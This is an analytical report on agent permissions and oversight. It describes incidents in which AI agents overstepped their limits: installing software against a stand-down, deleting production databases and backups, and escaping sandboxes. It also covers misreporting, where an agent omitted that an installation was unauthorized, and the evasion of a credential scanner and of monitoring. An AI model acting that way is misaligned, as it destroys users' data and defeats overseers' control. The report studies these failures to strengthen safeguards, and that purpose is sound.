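Part of the case for the new default was speed. Anthropic says auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but these users chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This shows that auto mode reduces interruptions, as intended, but doesn't show that the extra freedom is safe.

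Vorwerck interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode. At one of them, the business software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, if errors are independent and each session has about 26 reviewed actions, 10% of sessions would contain a false alarm. Gusto would have to check a sample of the denials to know whether they were useful.

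The interviews give more detail on where users take permissions back. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own code but reviews each pull request comment that Claude writes on his behalf. An engineer at Gusto checks every tool call by hand when Claude works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so they may be unusually careful.

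### What the flagged sessions can show

In the August comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. It counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, which meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

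These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including those 63, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flagged attempts that the classifier had blocked, the rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though both modes caused serious harm equally often. The opposite bias is also possible, in which case auto mode's benefit would be larger than the percentages suggest.

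Users' choice of mode may also have skewed the result, because auto mode was still optional in May and June and Anthropic advised people to review work on production systems themselves. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so readers can't tell how much of the gap could be due to chance.

The August change made a better comparison possible because many users who had never chosen a mode switched at about the same time. Anthropic could compare serious harm per 100,000 sessions among those users before and after August 14, using all their sessions or a random sample of them, not just flagged ones. New models and features would still complicate the result, but differences between cautious and adventurous users would matter much less.

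### Independent measurements of excess permissions

Academic studies have measured the related problem of agents using more power than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a low-privilege tool could complete, but also gave them more powerful tools. Six models used excessive privilege more than 30% of the time. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

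The models used excessive privilege more often when tools failed. Many quickly moved to a broader tool instead of trying another narrow one. Unused permissions are therefore more dangerous than they look. An agent at the shop might go months without using an administrator's payment tool, then try it when the ordinary refund tool times out.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested the effect of telling models how much privilege each tool carries. On the larger models, this cut premature use of over-privileged tools by half to two thirds, but in most models it mainly delayed escalation until the standard tools had failed. Combining this information with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better than either measure alone, but according to the study, the information can't replace enforcement. Removing the administrator's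 tool is safer than labeling it if the shop's agent never needs it.

Software that users install can also lead an agent to do more than its task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Its counts imply that it detected about 6,590 skills with actions that went beyond the user's task, such as collecting or sending out more data than necessary. The researchers checked some of the detections by hand and found most of them valid. The problem came mainly from the plain-language instructions, so a company that reviews only a skill's code would miss much of it. About a third of the detected skills were in the "tools" category, though this may be partly because many skills are of that kind.

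None of these studies counts the permissions that working agents hold but never use, and public code is a poor place to look for them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) analyzed 10,008 public repositories that contained agent configuration files. Its search for permissions found 31 confirmed matches, a rate of under 1%. The paper treats this rate as only indicative, partly because the files have no standard way of writing permissions. An audit like this would also miss most rules that come from "don't ask again", because Claude Code saves them in a local file and, as *Claude Code (Part 4)* notes, automatically keeps that file out of the shared repository.

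A company can do this count on its own machines. The shop could list the programmer's allow rules, search three months of session logs for commands each rule approved, and delete the rules with no matches. It would also need to review the broad rules she does use. If her "python" rule has approved only two scripts, two narrow rules could replace it.

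## Incident reports: agents that acted beyond what their role allowed

A permission can go unused for weeks and then cause damage the first time an agent uses it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that installed software the head of a university lab had decided against earlier the same day. The agent had run for about two weeks with unrestricted access to the lab's command line and no recorded trouble of this kind.

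### An installation nobody approved

The lab, at the University of Cincinnati, used six agents. One ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and handled daily work. Another ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and acted as an independent reviewer, but only when the head of the lab opened a session with it. Nothing checked the daily agent's commands before they ran on the computer. Its written guidelines included instructions to ask about anything uncertain and to try to work things out before asking, but nothing about installing software.

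Six hours before the incident, the head of the lab showed both agents a new developer tool. The daily agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown that the lab needed it, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then messaged the daily agent to stand down, and the daily agent acknowledged the message.

Later, the lab's head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread was an enthusiastic write-up for human developers, not an attack. When he asked for the day's insights, the agent called the lab's software brittle and presented the tool as the solution. He replied "continué", by which he meant "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn.

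| Minutes after the thread arrived | What the agent did | Result | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Treated "continué" as consent | Installation began | An approval that names the exact action |
| 3 | Tried to install the tool's add-ons in the lab's project | The installer stopped for confirmation | A stored rule recording the earlier refusal |
| 4 | Tried again | The confirmation step failed; 107 add-ons went in and overwrote the register of the lab's own 17 | A confirmation that only a person can give |
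| 6–9 | Tried twice to set up the tool's login, and in between installed the tool for the whole computer | The logins failed; the installation succeeded | A new approval before reaching beyond the project |
| 10 | Tried to install a system package as administrator | The operating system refused | A new approval, though here the account's own limits held |

At minute 12, the head of the lab noticed and told the agent to stop, and it did.

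The stand-down, like the programmer's "don't push" message to Claude Code, was only text in a conversation. A deny rule on installation commands would have blocked them at minute 3 regardless of what was in the thread.

An agent can also mistake an ambiguous reply for approval. If the shop's manager types "ok" under a message that describes a complaint and also proposes a $400 refund, she may only mean that she has read it. Tying each approval to one exact action would avoid this.

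After most of the failures, the agent tried something with wider reach, as models in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* did when their narrow tools failed. Each of the agent's steps looked like a fix for the one before, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence if asked at the start. Weber and Taneja's promotion rule would have required a person's recorded authorization for even the first increase in reach.

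The account's lack of administrator rights was the limit that held, and it didn't depend on the agent's judgment. Cuadros and Maiga think the next steps would probably have given the agent access to email, calendars and cloud services for the first time. Their appendix lists calendar and email-drafting skills among the agent's existing tools, so the agent may have gained less new access than they suggest.

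#### The cleanup

Eighteen hours later, the daily agent reported to the reviewing agent that an installation had failed because a component was missing. It didn't mention that nobody had authorized the installation. The reviewing agent found the tool on its own during a routine review and removed it, but missed the 107 add-ons and the overwritten register. A forensic review found them three days after the incident.

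When the head of the lab later questioned the daily agent step by step, it described the same events as a violation of its instructions. The same model produced both accounts, so Cuadros and Maiga rely on the system logs and treat the agent's explanations as secondary.

The paper argues that refusals should become rules that software enforces, but the fix it records at the lab is weaker. The reviewing agent updated the core configuration with a "zero tolerance" section on system changes, and the daily agent acknowledged it, as it had acknowledged the stand-down.

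"Ambient persuasion" is their provisional name for ordinary content that precedes an unauthorized action. The case doesn't show that the thread caused the agent's action, because the agent had recommended the same tool six hours earlier and the lab's setup would have let it install the tool at any time. Cuadros also built the system and took part in the incident. Running the same setup many times, with and without the thread, would show whether the thread mattered.

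### Credentials wider than the task

Anthropic reports an internal near miss in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier compared the request with the role and blocked the action.

The request and the kind of action were legitimate, but the choice of role was wrong. An allow rule for "assign a role" would have let the assignment through, while a coded gate that allowed only a short list of billing roles would have blocked it without any judgment. A ceiling that kept the account Claude was using from assigning administrator roles would also have stopped the attempt, even with the classifier down.

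In another case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a third, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small isolated computing environments) and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. The classifier stopped both. Anthropic chose these three examples for the article announcing auto mode as the default, and did not publish a list of actions the classifier let through.

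#### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. AWS treated the agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

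Amazon rejects this account. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also says that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon agent. Amazon says that outage didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service.

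The two accounts agree that the engineer's role allowed more than it should have. A person with that role could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but engineers tend to use only a small part of their permissions and usually know which commands are dangerous. An agent that inherits the whole role may try any permitted action that looks like a solution.

It is unclear whether Kiro asked before deleting anything. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which makes it more likely that Kiro didn't ask, probably because somebody had changed the default. If it did ask, somebody approved the deletion.

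AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In December 2026 it also previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, an article on a small trade site. A separate identity lets an administrator give an agent fewer permissions than its operator has, but an administrator in a hurry can still copy the operator's permissions.

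#### A database and its backups

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second production case. An agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task on a test copy of a system belonging to the company PocketOS. It used an access token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting service. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed its user to destroy production data. The agent deleted the production database and all of its volume-level backups in about nine seconds.

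No user could interrupt that in time, so the useful controls all come earlier: a narrower token, an approval before any deletion, or backups that the same token can't reach. With those backups, the company would have lost some hours of work instead of its data.

The case also shows that a grant's stated purpose can differ from its real scope. Someone listing the agent's permissions might well have written "domains". The shop could avoid this mistake by testing each credential on a dummy account before giving it to the agent, to see whether it allows actions it shouldn't. The test would show, for example, whether the parcel-tracking token can delete orders, without putting real orders at risk.

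### What changes as autonomy rises

The PocketOS case is one of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues took from two public databases of AI failures. They define agents broadly, including chatbots and driver-assistance systems. They classed 453 cases as low-autonomy because a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high-autonomy because the agent acted on its own between points of human involvement.

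Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 kinds and found all 12 in both the low-autonomy and high-autonomy groups, though in different forms. For example, authority granted for one purpose can spread to another at either level. In a low-autonomy case, Microsoft's Copilot kept showing content from code repositories after their owners had made them private. In the Kiro case, Wang and colleagues say the agent inherited an engineer's place in an approval process and changed a live system. They present the press account as fact and leave out Amazon's denial.

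These shares are their counts divided by the size of each group, for the kinds of incident most relevant to permissions. One incident can belong to several kinds.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 38% | 38% |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| Authority granted for one purpose spread to others | 4% | 12% |
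| Somebody tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 6% | 7% |
| Nobody could undo or repair the result | 5% | 8% |

Agents overstepped equally often in both groups of reports, but the time available to respond differed greatly. This fits the nine-second deletion, although Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. The databases contain what journalists and volunteers noticed. The products also differ, with many conversational chatbots in one group and many coding agents in the other. To isolate the effect of autonomy, somebody would have to run the same agent on the same tasks at two levels of autonomy.

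Wang and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes, not whether it happens. The evidence for this is thin. They found every kind of failure in both groups, so low autonomy doesn't rule any of them out, but it could still make them much rarer or less harmful, as when an employee discards a bad draft refund.

Their cases make a better argument that a stop button should act on the harness, so that no further tool calls run whatever the model writes next. An AI alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, delete her email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it permanently deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and ended the program. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The stop commands and the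 freeze both reached the agents as messages. The agent in the Cincinnati lab did obey "Stop", but a shop shouldn't depend on an agent obeying a message.

#### Frequency and prevented cases

None of these reports includes the number of agents that did similar work without trouble, so we can't tell from them how often such failures occur. The Cincinnati lab comes closest to providing a rate, with one event in about 15 days. If such events happen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every three days to one every 20 months. This range probably overstates the frequency, because labs without such an event had no reason to publish.

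The collection isn't complete either. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 database records that their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases. Nobody knows how many incidents never reached a database. Without the forensic review, the lab might not have learned about most of the damage.

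Incident reports also make controls look worse than they are. Suppose an approval step stops 99 of every 100 bad refunds, and journalists write only about the one that gets through. A reader who sees only those reports might conclude that approval steps are useless. Anthropic's three published near misses, in which controls worked, correct this only slightly, because Anthropic chose which ones to publish and they don't show how many there were in total.

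### OpenAI's withdrawals and restorations of access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, is a rare account of how a company took permissions back from an agent. It concerns a model built to work alone for very long periods, which some staff were using internally.

In one evaluation, a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its method on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

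In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model disguised the token and continued, and wrote in its comments that it was doing this to avoid the scanner. OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve, much as harmless permissions can be dangerous in combination.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model, then trained it to remember its instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A separate reviewer would probably be a stronger check, because the user wants the task finished.

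Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that those they missed were low severity, but it gives no counts. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model could reach in its pod, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI seems to have based the severity rating more on the actual outcome than on the potential harm.

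OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since access returned. It doesn't say how many sessions ran in that time, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate the way the shop did with its 3,000 refunds.

#### From the July break-in to the September pause

Also in July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their restrictions and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later restored a narrower way to run code and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI also cut back standing privileges. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning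 (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

Under the same changes, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a fail-closed rule for escalations, and few companies state one so plainly. The work can still continue for up to an hour, so the rule is fast enough for an agent that spends an hour probing its sandbox but too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

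In September OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision hours after a September 25 disclosure about agents behaving unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later attributed the pause instead to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at September 20, before the disclosure. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the configuration incident to September 2, probably a mistake for September 20.

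The models returned with fewer permissions than before, because OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. To show that the new arrangement was safe, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents sometimes succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. This shows that the test was serious, but also that the environments still had ways out after OpenAI strengthened them in August, and the test can't rule out further flaws.

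OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had reported weaknesses from their own review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore chose and judged the evidence for restoring access and made the decision itself, three weeks before the public learned of it.

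No general halt has followed. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report from late November, describes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic debating whether to keep some future models inside the labs. OpenAI had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the week before.

OpenAI has also built a central service, Control Room, that can withdraw a model from a research job. Each job must register with Control Room, and each request for model output goes through only if the job is still authorized. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds and that the system fails closed, denying every request if Control Room goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time between the start of the trouble and the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI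 hasn't published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those stops followed false alarms.
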